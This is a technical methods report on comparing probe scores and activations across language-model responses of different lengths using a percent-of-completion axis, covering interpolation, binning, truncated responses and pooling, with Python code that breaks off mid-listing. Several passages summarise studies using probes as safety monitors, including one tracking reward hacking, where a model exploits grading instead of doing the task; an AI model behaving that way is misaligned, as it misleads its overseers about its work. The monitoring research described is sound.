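# Comparing activations across responses on a percent-of-completion axis

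## Why responses of different lengths need a common axis

A language model writes its response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Researchers with access to the model can record the intermediate results of the computation behind each token and use them to find when, during a response, a piece of information becomes readable inside the model. These recordings are hard to combine across responses because responses differ in length. If one response has 200 tokens and another has 2,000, it is not obvious which token of the longer one to compare with the hundredth token of the shorter one. A common solution is to express each token's position as a percentage of the whole response, so that every response runs from 0 to 100%, and then average the recordings at equal percentages.

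### From tokens to trajectories

In this report, a response is everything the model generates after the prompt. For many current models, this includes long reasoning before the answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a fixed-length list of numbers called an activation (many papers call it the hidden state). *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) gives the sizes for two models of the Llama family. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. A 200-token response from the smaller model therefore yields about 26 million numbers, and a 2,000-token response yields ten times as many.

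Nobody can read such lists by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that recovers some property from the activation. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains why the classifier should be simple: if a predictor of low capacity succeeds, the activations must hold the information in an easily accessible form. The most common type, the linear probe, turns the activation *h* at token *k* into a score:

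*s*ₖ = σ(*w* · *h*ₖ + *b*)

Here *w* holds one learned weight for each number in the activation, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The resulting probe score estimates the probability that the property is present. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. Probes began as diagnostic tools, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors for deception or high-stakes situations.

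A probe applied at every token of a *T*-token response gives an ordered series of scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ. This series and the series of activations it is computed from are both trajectories.

### Why anyone averages trajectories

A single response's trajectory reveals little about when answers become readable in general, because trajectories differ between responses. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would finally choose. On a history question, the probe was over 90% confident from the first reasoning step to the last. On a question about Python, the probe settled on one option with about 90% confidence, then switched to another around step 38, when the model began considering a difference between two versions of the language.

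Some quantities do not even exist for a single response. At any given token the probe has either picked the right option or it has not; accuracy at that point is the fraction of many responses in which it has. Boppana and colleagues plotted this accuracy against relative position in the reasoning trace. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly call for recall, it was high from the beginning, well before the text of the reasoning gave the answer away. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond it started much lower and climbed gradually. (Their probes pool the activations of all tokens so far, because a linear probe on single tokens did little better than chance. The result is still one prediction per token, so the problem of length is the same.)

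Safety researchers also study when signs of unwanted behaviour appear in a response. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked token-level scores for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is graded instead of doing the task. In a Llama model the average score was highest early in the reasoning and then fell, while in a Qwen model it rose towards the end. Both patterns are averages over many responses, so they are defined only once the researchers have chosen which tokens to average together.

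### Three ways to match tokens

In the earlier example of a 200-token and a 2,000-token response, token 100 of the shorter response has three natural candidates for a match in the longer one.

| What the two tokens have in common | Partner of token 100 in the long response | Tokens of the long response beyond the reach of the short one |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the start (*k*) | token 100 | 201 to 2,000 |
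| Count back from the end (*T* − *k*) | token 1,900 | 1 to 1,800 |
| Share of the length (*k*/*T*) | token 1,000 | practically none |

Counting from the start pairs tokens that have the same amount of text before them. Counting back from the end pairs tokens that are equally far from completion. The share of the length pairs the middle with the middle, and it is this quantity that the percent axis uses. For token *k* of a response of *T* tokens, the normalized position is

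*u* = *k*/*T*

or the same number times 100 if one prefers percentages. Token 100 of the short response has *u* = 0.5, and so does token 1,000 of the long one. Most tokens of the long response have no exact partner: token 1,003 falls between tokens 100 and 101 of the short response. In practice, therefore, one has to interpolate or sort the tokens into bins.

Boppana and colleagues call this quantity relative position, and Wilhelm and colleagues call it generation progress. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divide the same fraction into ten equal bins and train linear probes to predict a token's bin from its activation. Their best probe was right 35.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. They caution that a probe can partly succeed by picking up how many tokens have gone by and how long such traces usually are. Because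 *k*/*T* measures only how much of the text exists, the word "progress" is misleading if it is taken to mean how much of the problem the model has solved.

One study of harmful requests uses all three ways of matching. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a linear probe on activations during the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be safe or unsafe. They measured position by the number of sentences already seen (the "prior") and the number still to come (the "foresight"), and in a separate analysis by the share of the reasoning seen so far. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of safe answers the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. With 50 more sentences to follow, probes trained for the purpose reached an F1 of about 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences, compared with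 35 to 40 after at most five. In the analysis by share, which used a probe trained on complete traces, F1 rose roughly linearly from about 50 at 0% to between 75 and 80 at 100%.

### What happens when short responses run out

Counting tokens from the start of each response leaves the data unchanged, but the short response has no tokens after the 200th. From token 201 onwards, the average therefore describes only the long response, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

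Suppose the probe score is 0.8 at every token of the short response and 0.4 at every token of the long one. The average is 0.6 through token 200, then drops to 0.4 at token 201, where only the long response remains. On a plot, the signal would seem to fade, although the score is constant within each response. With hundreds of responses of many lengths, the average declines gradually instead, which is worse because it is easier to mistake for a real effect. Counting back from the end causes the same problem, because only the long response has tokens more than 200 before the end.

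Harder problems tend to draw longer responses, which makes the damage greater than it would be if length varied by chance. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) shows how this affects a probe. The study used 1,500 problems from a mathematics benchmark, half easy and half hard by the benchmark's grading. The main model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. David trained a linear probe at fixed token counts from 4 to 512 to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct.

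The number of available responses fell from 1,500 at token 4 to 566 at token 512. Over the same range, the probe's accuracy on easy and hard problems combined stayed around 0.8 until past the hundredth token, then declined. David attributes the decline to a change in the sample, since responses to easy problems end sooner and the later points describe the hard problems that remain. He does not take it to mean that the model's activations carry less information about its success the longer it reasons. Within the easy group and within the hard group, accuracy stayed nearly constant.

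The solve rates can be used to check how large such an effect could be. David's other measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would reach an AUC of about 0.77 on the full sample, because most correct answers belong to easy problems and most incorrect answers to hard ones. Once only hard problems were left, its AUC would fall to 0.5. At token 4 the pooled AUC was 0.84, higher than in either group alone (0.77 for easy problems, 0.72 for hard ones), as one would expect if part of the pooled score comes from telling the groups apart.

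The AUC within each group was nearly constant only after an initial rise, to 0.84 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones by token 32. After token 256, most of the sampled answers were incorrect, and the estimates rest on a few hundred examples. David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, so the 566 that reached the last point had hit the limit, and some may count as incorrect only because they never got to an answer. These problems make the within-group curves less certain at the end than at the beginning, but they don't justify taking the pooled curve at face value.

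Researchers can repair the token-count axis by following a fixed set of responses that are all long enough. When David restricted the analysis to long chains, the early AUC stayed above 0.84. But this restriction excludes the short responses, and with them most of the easy problems.

### What the percent axis gains and what it gives up

On the percent axis, every response contributes at every position. The average at 90% covers the same responses as the average at 10%, so a slope between the two cannot come from responses dropping out. In the invented example above, the average of the two flat trajectories stays at 0.6 throughout. The average still combines easy and hard problems and can hide a difference between the two groups, but the mix does not change along the axis.

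Some evidence also suggests that the share of the length can be more informative than the token count. Chan and colleagues compared versions of one model with reasoning budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens, and the two curves of F1 against share of the reasoning followed the same line. If both versions used most of their budgets, the curves would have been far apart on a token-count axis. This result comes from one task and one family of models, so it may not hold for others.

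The percent axis doesn't show how many tokens have passed. One percent is two tokens of the short response and twenty of the long one, so "the answer becomes readable at 30%" means token 60 in one case and token 600 in the other. The axis also changes what a slope means. Wilhelm and colleagues measure how steeply the reward-hacking score rises over the last 20% of the generation, for reasoning of about 64 to 512 tokens. The last 20% is about 13 tokens in the shortest case and about 102 in the longest, so for the same slope on the percent axis, the score rises eight times as fast per token in the shortest case.

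An analyst also cannot compute *u* while the model is still writing, because *T* is unknown until the response ends. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had a model continue several times from the same partial trace. The continuations differed in length, so the same opening represented different amounts of progress. For example, a 100-token opening could be half of a 200-token response or a twentieth of a 2,000-token one. A percent axis therefore suits analysis of finished responses, but a monitor that acts during generation needs a token count or an estimate of the final length.

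Other sciences have made the same trade for decades. Chau, Young and Redekop (2005), in *Managing variability in the summary and comparison of gait data*, note that researchers often plot joint angles and forces over percentages of the gait cycle rather than over absolute time. The clinical study *Gait analysis reveals new outcome measures for monitoring disease progression* gives the usual reason, which is that rescaling each cycle to 100 points makes it possible to compare tests at different walking speeds. But strides are more alike than responses are. Each stride begins and ends when the same foot touches the ground, and the body goes through much the same movements in between. Even so, Chau and colleagues warn that averaging strides whose peaks do not line up can cancel the features researchers want to see. Responses to different questions all have a first and a last token, but comparing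 them by percentage assumes that their reasoning reaches comparable stages at comparable percentages.

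## Choosing where the axis starts and ends and what it counts

Before computing *u* = *k*/*T*, an analyst has to decide which tokens *T* includes, what to do when the last recorded token isn't the real end of the response, and whether to count tokens at all. Each choice can shift an event's position on the axis by tens of percentage points.

### The span

Suppose a model reasons for 700 tokens, then writes a 300-token final answer, and the probe score jumps at token 630. The jump comes 90% of the way through the reasoning trace (630/700) but 63% of the way through the whole response (630/1,000). Someone comparing a paper that reports the first figure with one that reports the second could conclude that the property becomes readable much earlier in one model, when only the denominator differs.

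A position in the trace, multiplied by the trace's share of the response, gives the position in the whole response (here 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%). That share varies between responses. If the same trace led to a 50-token answer, the reasoning would end at 93% of the response instead of 70%, and the jump would come at 84% instead of 63%. An average over whole responses at 80% therefore combines late reasoning in one response with answer-writing in another.

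For questions about the reasoning, the trace alone is the safer span, and Boppana et al. and Chan et al. both used it. Using the whole response makes sense when the property can appear anywhere in the text, or when the model doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer. An analyst who needs both parts can rescale each one separately, so that in every response the reasoning runs from 0 to 100% and the answer from 100 to 200%. The jump then stays at 90%, and token 730 falls at 110%.

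In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) use this layout for the prompt and the reasoning. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its final response would be harmful and whether its answer to a maths problem would be wrong. Their plots show the prompt from 0 to 100% and the reasoning from 100 to 200%, so a reader can see how well the probes predict these outcomes before the reasoning begins.

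The drawback is that the scale changes at the boundary. With a 100-token prompt and a 2,000-token trace, one percent covers one token of the prompt but 20 tokens of the trace. A score that rises at a constant rate per token therefore looks 20 times steeper over the trace, so a bend at 100% alone doesn't show that the reasoning changed anything.

In another part of the study, Chrabaszcz and colleagues resample the prompt and reasoning together as one series of 512 values. They feed it to a neural network along with a second series that marks which values belong to the prompt. The network needs this marker because the boundary between prompt and reasoning varies across responses. It falls near value 51 for a 100-token prompt with 900 tokens of reasoning, and at value 256 when the two parts are equally long. An averaged curve has no such marker, so it is better to scale the parts separately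 when plotting.

The first generated token has *u* = 1/*T*, so 0% can be used for activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), probes that used these activations to predict whether the answer would be correct reached an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62. A curve that starts above chance may therefore reflect how hard the question is, and an analyst who leaves out the 0% point could mistake this for something the model worked out in its first few sentences.

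### Responses that hit the token limit

Researchers usually cap the number of tokens a model may generate. When a response hits the cap, *T* is the cap instead of the length the response would have had, which overstates every position in the response by an unknown amount. For example, if a response needed 2,000 tokens and the cap was 1,000, token 800 appears at 80%, although the model was only 40% of the way through.

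This matters most when the analysis compares groups. Suppose the probe score rises steadily from 0.2 at the start of every response to 0.9 at its true end, whether the response is correct or incorrect. Suppose also that the cap stops 5% of the correct responses and 40% of the incorrect ones, always at their halfway point, where the score is 0.55. At an apparent 100%, the correct group then averages 0.88 and the incorrect group 0.76, a gap of 0.12 that comes entirely from the cap.

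Cut-off responses are easy to find, because they lack the special token with which a model ends its response. If the cap fell during the final answer, the reasoning trace is complete, and the response can stay in an analysis of the trace alone. For the others there are three options:

- **Exclude them.** This keeps the axis honest but tilts the sample towards easy problems. In David's study, it would remove 38% of the responses.
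- **Report them separately**, on an axis that counts tokens from the start. The cap doesn't affect those positions.
- **Generate them again with a higher cap.** It is better to continue from the stored text than to start over, because a fresh sample would be a different response. The activations already recorded remain valid, since in these models a token's activation does not depend on later tokens. Only the positions have to be recomputed.

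The last option is best when the computing budget allows it. A few responses will usually still need to be reported separately, because some get stuck repeating themselves and would hit any cap. In every case, the analyst should state how many responses in each group hit the cap, because a reader cannot judge the right-hand end of the curve without that number.

### Tokens, sentences, paragraphs or steps

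Percent of completion can also be measured in sentences, paragraphs or reasoning steps. Paragraph *j* of *P*, for example, is at position *j*/*P*. The axis gives every unit the same width, so the choice of unit determines how fast a response appears to progress.

In a 700-token trace with seven 50-token paragraphs followed by a 350-token paragraph of calculation, the calculation starts at 50% if we count tokens and at 88% if we count paragraphs. The paragraph count is closer to what most people would mean by progress if the calculation is a single step in the argument, written out at length, but the token count is closer if the model works out something new on every line.

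Counting tokens doesn't require anyone to decide where each unit ends. Sentence counts, which Chan and colleagues used for some of their analyses, become unreliable in code and formulas, where full stops don't mark the ends of sentences. Paragraph counts depend on formatting, so the same reasoning produces many more units when a model writes it in short bullet points than in blocks. Reasoning steps are closest to what researchers want to count, but somebody has to define a step, and the curve may change with the definition. Larger units also make the axis coarser. In a response with eight paragraphs, positions are 12.5 percentage points apart.

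Xu and colleagues used paragraphs because they wanted to know whether a model's activations reflect how much each piece of reasoning improves its chance of a correct answer. To measure that chance, they stopped a response at the end of a paragraph, had the model complete it several times, and calculated the share of completions that reached a correct answer. The change in this share from one paragraph to the next is the temporal-difference error, a quantity from reinforcement learning. If 3 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the error is +0.5 (ignoring a discount factor that they also allow for). They then trained a probe to predict this error from the activation at the end of the paragraph.

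With ten completions at each point, the eight-paragraph trace above would take 80 completions if measured once per paragraph, or 7,000 if measured at every token. The chance of success can also change noticeably over a paragraph, but rarely does over a single token. Xu and colleagues tested the probe by having the model write four candidates at each paragraph boundary and keeping the one the probe scored highest. On a maths benchmark, this gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random, so the paragraph-level readings carry usable information.

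For training and evaluation, Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs with an error above 0.3 in either direction. Averaging these readings at each position *j*/*P* would therefore show the size of the large changes, but not how often they happen. An analyst who wants a curve over the whole response has to keep the paragraphs with smaller errors too.

Whatever the unit, the analyst must also decide how to get one value from its tokens. The usual choices are the value at the last token and the mean over the unit. The maximum is riskier, because a long paragraph is more likely to contain a high value just because it has more tokens.

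### When the score depends on the token count

The same problem affects the probes in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, on a larger scale. For each token, a small neural network turns the activation into a list of features *f*. The probe then keeps the highest value that each feature has reached so far,

*m*ₖ = max(*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₖ)

and computes its score from a weighted sum of these maxima, combined over several layers. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this cumulative max-pooling. The maxima can only rise or stay level. The score can still fall, because some weights are negative, and a new high in a feature with a negative weight pulls it down.

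A running maximum depends on how many tokens it has covered, even if nothing about the reasoning changes. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of triggering some feature, independently of its position. The chance that the feature has appeared at least once after *k* tokens is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. On the percent axis, a short and a long trace then look quite different:

| Position in the trace | 200-token trace | 2,000-token trace |
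|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% (10 tokens) | 63% (100 tokens) |
| 25% | 39% (50 tokens) | 99% (500 tokens) |
| 100% | 87% (200 tokens) | practically 100% (2,000 tokens) |

Plotted against token count, the two traces would follow the same curve. If incorrect answers come from longer traces, as they often do, the percent axis will separate correct from incorrect responses early on, even though the feature is equally common per token in both. The maximum also includes the prompt tokens, so the score at the start of the reasoning already depends on the prompt's content and length.

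A running mean over the reasoning alone is less sensitive to length. If the feature's average level depends only on the share of the trace completed, so does the mean up to that point, and extra tokens only make it less noisy. The first version of the paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues seemed to rule this option out, because its abstract, which is also on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports near-random results for average pooling. In the revised version, they attribute those results to a number format that rounded away the small differences the probe relied on. After the correction, average and max pooling both reach AUCs between 0.785 and 0.974.

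### The same experiment on two axes

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also asked how much of the reasoning is needed to predict the outcome. They cut each trace short, described the probe's trajectory up to the cut by features such as its slope and volatility, and trained a second classifier on those features. When they cut at a percentage of the trace, prediction of maths errors came close to its peak with about 5% of the reasoning, while prediction of harmfulness improved gradually with more of the trace. Their explanation is that incorrect maths reasoning produces an unstable trajectory almost at once, while for harmfulness the most informative feature is where the trajectory settles.

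In an appendix they repeated the analysis with cuts at a fixed number of tokens, and the order reversed. Harmfulness prediction was flat beyond about 1,000 tokens, while maths prediction was still improving at 4,000. Their maths traces vary about sixfold in length, so the two kinds of cut select very different text. If the traces ran from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, for example, a cut at 5% would fall anywhere from token 50 to token 300. A cut at token 1,000 would come at the end of the shortest trace and 17% of the way through the longest.

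The different mix of stages does not fully explain the reversal, though. The first 4,000 tokens of a trace include its first 5% unless the trace is longer than 80,000 tokens. If the first 5% were enough, a classifier given 4,000 tokens should have had little room to improve. One possible explanation is that a cut at 5% reveals the final length, *T*. The cut is calculated from *T*, so a 50-token piece must come from a 1,000-token trace, and a 300-token piece from a 6,000-token one. Several trajectory features grow with the number of tokens, including the count of peaks, the longest run of tokens above a threshold, and the running maximum. If long traces more often end in wrong answers, the classifier could predict errors from length without detecting any instability.

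This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by training a classifier on only the number of tokens in the first 5% and comparing its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the full set of features. If the two AUCs are close, the early peak mostly reflects length.

The 5% figure also calls for caution because accuracy that is "close to its peak" can still be modest. In the paper's first version, the authors trained and cross-validated the second classifier on the evaluation data, and they described the result as an upper bound. When they stopped training it on data from the benchmark used for testing, its maths predictions were no better than the probe's final score alone for five of the seven models.

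## Resampling one response by interpolation or binning

After choosing the span and the unit, the analyst needs the same number of values from each trajectory, even though the trajectories differ in length. Interpolation estimates the score at fixed points along the axis from the scores of the tokens on either side. Binning divides the axis into equal intervals and averages the scores of the tokens in each one. The two methods give similar curves for short, smooth trajectories but introduce different errors for long or jagged ones.

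### The two algorithms

A response of six tokens with probe scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 is enough to show how both work.

For interpolation, place token *k* of *T* at

(*k* − 1)/(*T* − 1)

This puts the first token at exactly 0 and the last at exactly 1, whereas *k*/*T* would leave the start of the axis empty. (The two formulas never differ by more than 1/*T*.) Then choose a grid, here 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A grid point *g*, written as a fraction, falls at token number

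*p* = 1 + *g*(*T* − 1)

which is usually not a whole number. Round *p* down to get the token on its left, *k*, and call the remainder *a*. The resampled value is the weighted mean of the two neighbours, with more weight on the closer one:

(1 − *a*) *s*ₖ + *a* *s*ₖ₊₁

| Grid point | *p* | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | token 1 alone | 0.10 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
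| 50% | 3.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 4.75 | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 6 | token 6 alone | 0.70 |

If the analysis uses the end of the prompt as its 0% point, the trajectory has *T* + 1 values numbered from 0 to *T*, and *k*/*T* is the right formula. Anderson stores trajectories in this form. *Adaptive Second-Order Solvers for Fast Stochastic Diffusion Sampling* (2026) applies the same formula to a solver for diffusion models, which turn noise into data over many steps. The solver takes a different number of steps on each run, and interpolation makes it possible to average the runs. Each run is an ordered list of times, so linear interpolation loses little, but it can lose more on probe scores because they can jump at any token.

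Binning divides the response into a chosen number of bins *B* and puts token *k* in bin number *kB*/*T*, rounded up. With three bins, the toy response splits into tokens 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and the bin means are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. With four bins, the groups are token 1, tokens 2–3, token 4 and tokens 5–6, and the means are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. The four-bin means include the peak of 0.9 only because token 4 has a bin to itself. Interpolation missed the peak because token 4 is at 60% and the grid has no point there.

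The rounding rule affects which bin a token near an edge falls into. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues define ten intervals that include their left edge but not their right, so on a literal reading the last token, at exactly 100%, belongs to none of them. Rounding up avoids this. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cut trajectories into thirds with NumPy's array_split, which gives spare tokens to the earlier parts, so 100 tokens are split into 34, 33 and 33.

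Neither linear interpolation nor bin averaging suits a yes-or-no marker, because both can produce a meaningless value such as 0.5 at the boundary between prompt and reasoning. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues resample to 512 values, they interpolate the scores linearly but give each grid point the marker of its nearest token.

### What interpolation skips and what it makes up

A natural grid has 101 points, one for each percent from 0 to 100. In a 2,000-token response, neighbouring points are 19.99 tokens apart. Each of the 99 inner points uses two tokens and each end point uses one, so the curve depends on only 200 tokens, and the scores of the other 1,800 have no effect on it.

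Interpolating scores onto a fixed grid does little harm if the score changes slowly. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that scores read from single tokens, without pooling, moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 101-point curve interpolated from such scores depends heavily on which tokens are closest to the grid points.

Regular patterns can produce a false trend. Suppose the score is 1 at every twentieth token of a 2,000-token response and 0 everywhere else, perhaps because the probe reacts to line breaks. The true average is 0.05 throughout. The grid points are slightly less than 20 tokens apart, so each one lands slightly closer to a high-scoring token than the point before. The high-scoring token gets a weight of 0.01 at 1%, 0.5 at 50%, and 1 at 100%, so the interpolated curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Such errors, known as aliasing,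 largely cancel over many responses of varied lengths, but they can't be detected from the curve of a single response.

The grid has more points than a short response has tokens. A 50-token response, for example, yields 101 values, and about half of them add no new measurement. If the score jumps from 0 at token 25 to 1 at token 26, interpolation puts 0.5 at the 50% mark, although the probe never produced that score. This is harmless on a plot, but a statistical test that treated the 101 values as separate measurements would overstate the evidence.

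### What binning does to spikes and noise

Every token contributes to a bin mean, so binning handles the line-break example well. With 20 bins, each bin holds 100 tokens, five of which score 1, so every bin has the correct mean of 0.05.

Each bin holds more tokens in a longer response, so averaging shrinks a one-token spike more. Suppose one token scores 1 and all the others score 0. With 20 bins, the bin containing the spike averages 0.01 in a 2,000-token response, where it holds 100 tokens, and 0.33 in a 60-token response, where it holds three. The same spike therefore looks 33 times stronger in the short response.

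The noise in a bin's mean also depends on how many tokens the bin contains. If each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.03 for 100 tokens and 0.17 for three. Neighbouring tokens usually have related scores, so averaging reduces noise less than this in real long responses, but short responses still give noisier curves.

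A response with fewer tokens than bins leaves some bins empty. The six-token example in eight bins has nothing in bins 1 and 5. It is better to use fewer bins than to fill the gaps with zeros, which would add false low scores, or to skip them. Skipping them leaves short responses out of the average at some positions but not others, which brings back the drop-out problem that the percent axis was supposed to solve.

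### Smoothing, maxima and fixed blocks

An analyst who prefers interpolation can first smooth the trajectory by replacing each score with the mean score of the tokens around it. If the averaging window is about as wide as the grid spacing, every token contributes and aliasing mostly disappears.

The averaging window can be a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the response, but neither makes both spike height and sharpness on the percent axis comparable across responses of different lengths. With a 20-token window, a one-token spike of height 1 averages to 0.05 in every response and the noise is comparable, but the window covers 1% of a 2,000-token response and a third of a 60-token one. With a fixed share, events are equally sharp on the percent axis, but spike height and noise again depend on response length.

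Smoothing can also distort the ends of a response, where part of the window lies outside it. Standard convolution routines treat the missing tokens as zeros. In the toy example, a three-token average at the last token would then be (0.5 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.4, a drop that isn't in the data. Dividing by the number of tokens present gives 0.6. *Grid cells show field-to-field variability* (2017) describes a version of this correction for windows of any shape, developed for gaps in the tracking of rats' positions. The method smooths the series with zeros in the gaps, smooths a second series that is 1 where data exist and 0 where they don't, and divides the first result by the second.

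A running mean over all tokens so far is a poor substitute for a local window, although it also looks smooth. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that it responds less and less as the trace gets longer. At token 1,000, a new score between 0 and 1 can move the mean by at most 0.001.

Taking the maximum in each bin preserves a spike at its full height, whatever the length of the response. But as with the maximum over a paragraph, a bin with more tokens tends to have a higher maximum from noise alone. If there is no spike and the scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score among three tokens is 0.38 on average, and the highest among 100 tokens is 0.55. To determine whether and when a brief event occurred, it is safer to find the event in the original tokens and record its position than to look for it in a resampled curve.

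Another way to equalize noise is to fix the size of the blocks instead of their number. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) averages activations over consecutive blocks of 500 tokens. Every full block then averages the same number of tokens, but longer traces still have more blocks. Vilas and colleagues don't need a common axis because they reduce each trace to a few summary numbers. An analyst who wants an average curve would have to interpolate between blocks, and 500-token blocks are too coarse for that except in very long traces.

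### What to compute before resampling

Interpolation, binning and averaging over responses all take weighted means, with weights that add up to 1. A linear probe's raw output *w* · *h* + *b*, called the logit, is therefore the same whether you apply the probe before or after these steps. Applying it first saves a great deal of memory, because you resample one number per token instead of thousands.

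Converting logits to probabilities breaks this equality, because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1. Two tokens with logits 0 and 6 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.998, which average to 0.75. Averaging the logits first gives 3, which converts to a probability of 0.95.

The 0.75 is the average probability that the probe assigned, which is what readers will usually assume the curve shows. Converting logits to probabilities before averaging also keeps response length from affecting a binned curve. Suppose the logits are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. Averaging the logits and then converting gives about 0.89 on average in a three-token bin and 0.95 in a 100-token bin, so the longer response appears to have a higher score. Converting each token first gives 0.80 in both. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues convert to probabilities before they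 interpolate. Probabilities hardly move near 0 or 1, so an analyst interested in changes there can keep the scores as logits throughout and label the axis accordingly.

Norms and cosines should also be computed before resampling. The norm is the length of an activation vector, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions average to a vector of length 0. Random variation cancels in the same way, so bins with more tokens tend to have shorter mean activations.

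Changes from one token to the next need particular care because, as in the earlier examples, a slope on the percent axis depends on the length of the response:

slope per percent = slope per token × *T*/100

To measure how fast the score changes as the model writes, an analyst should compute the differences between tokens first and then resample them.

Anderson's measurements show how badly the reverse order can go wrong. He subtracts each token's activation from the next token's, then takes the cosine between successive differences. The average cosine is about −0.4, so each step tends to undo part of the one before. Anderson attributes this to an oscillation in how these models compute. The average alone is weak evidence for that, because activations that varied independently from token to token would give about −0.5.

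Suppose someone interpolates a 51-token response to 101 points before taking the differences. Each gap between adjacent tokens then contains two steps in the same direction, with a cosine of 1. Roughly half the pairs of successive steps have this value and the rest still average −0.4, so the overall average becomes +0.3 and the interpolation alone makes the zigzag look like steady movement.

Neuroscientists use the safer order for recordings from nerve cells. In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), the animals in some experiments set their own pace, so trials differed in length. The researchers computed smoothed firing rates on the original time axis, then stretched the trials to line up their events. Stretching first would have halved the apparent firing rate in any trial stretched to twice its length.

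Dividing a measure by length afterwards does not always correct for length. Vilas and colleagues measure the distance between the average activations of the first and last blocks and divide it by the number of blocks. This works if the distance grows in proportion to length. If short and long traces cover the same distance, the division gives the long ones a lower value. Another of their measures adds up the changes between successive blocks without dividing, so it tends to grow with length. Across three reasoning models and three kinds of problem, the two measures predicted correct answers with average AUCs of 0.71 and 0.74. Correct answers tended to have larger values of the divided measure and smaller values of the undivided one. Both patterns would appear if shorter traces were more often correct, so these measures should also be compared with length alone.

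### How fine the grid should be

A coarse grid can show that something changed between two points, but not where. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used a four-point grid. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it reason about whether to speak up or stay silent, then trained linear probes to predict its decision from the activations at 25, 50 and 75% of the reasoning and at its end.

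At 25, 50 and 75% completion, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. At the end it was 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late rather than gradually. The results do support a late rise, but it could begin just after 75% and continue steadily to the end, or happen entirely at the last token. In a 400-token trace, it could therefore start anywhere in the last 100 tokens.

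The exact place where the AUC jumps matters because the model may state its decision in words before the reasoning ends. Mendi and Bent warn, when discussing the reasons the model gives, that a probe at the end may pick up the explanation the model has just written. If the AUC jumps only after the model has written its decision, the probe has found nothing that a reader couldn't get from the text. A jump about 50 tokens before the model writes its decision would be more interesting.

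More probes in the last quarter would locate the rise more precisely. The analyst can test 87.5% first, then the middle of whichever half contains the rise, and so on. Three extra probes reduce the range from 25 percentage points to about three, provided that there is only one rise. However, the study has only 196 examples, and each probe trains on 70% of them and is tested on the remaining 59 or so. Testing more positions doesn't add examples, so each new AUC is about as uncertain as the old ones, and a curve with 100 such points will have some bumps by chance.

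The right number of bins also depends on what the analyst calculates in each bin. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divides reasoning traces into 50 intervals to test how well position alone predicts what a passage is doing, such as extracting facts from the question or giving the final answer. It divides the same traces into only five intervals to evaluate a probe separately in each part, since each interval needs enough passages of every kind. Boppana and colleagues use 20 bins of 5% each for average curves, a reasonable compromise.

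### Code and default choices

The following Python functions smooth, interpolate and bin a list of scores for one response. `mean` comes from Python's `statistics` module.

```python
from statistics import mean

def smooth(s, width):                    # width: odd number of tokens
    half = width // 2
    return [mean(s[max(0, k - half): k + half + 1])
            for k in range(len(s))]      # window shrinks at the ends

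def interpolate(s, points=101):          # needs at least two tokens
    T = len(s)
    out = []
    for i in range(points):
        p = i * (T - 1) / (points - 1)   # token number, counted from 0
        k = min(int(p), T - 2)
        a = p - k
        out.append((1 - a) * s[k] + a * s[k + 1])
    return out

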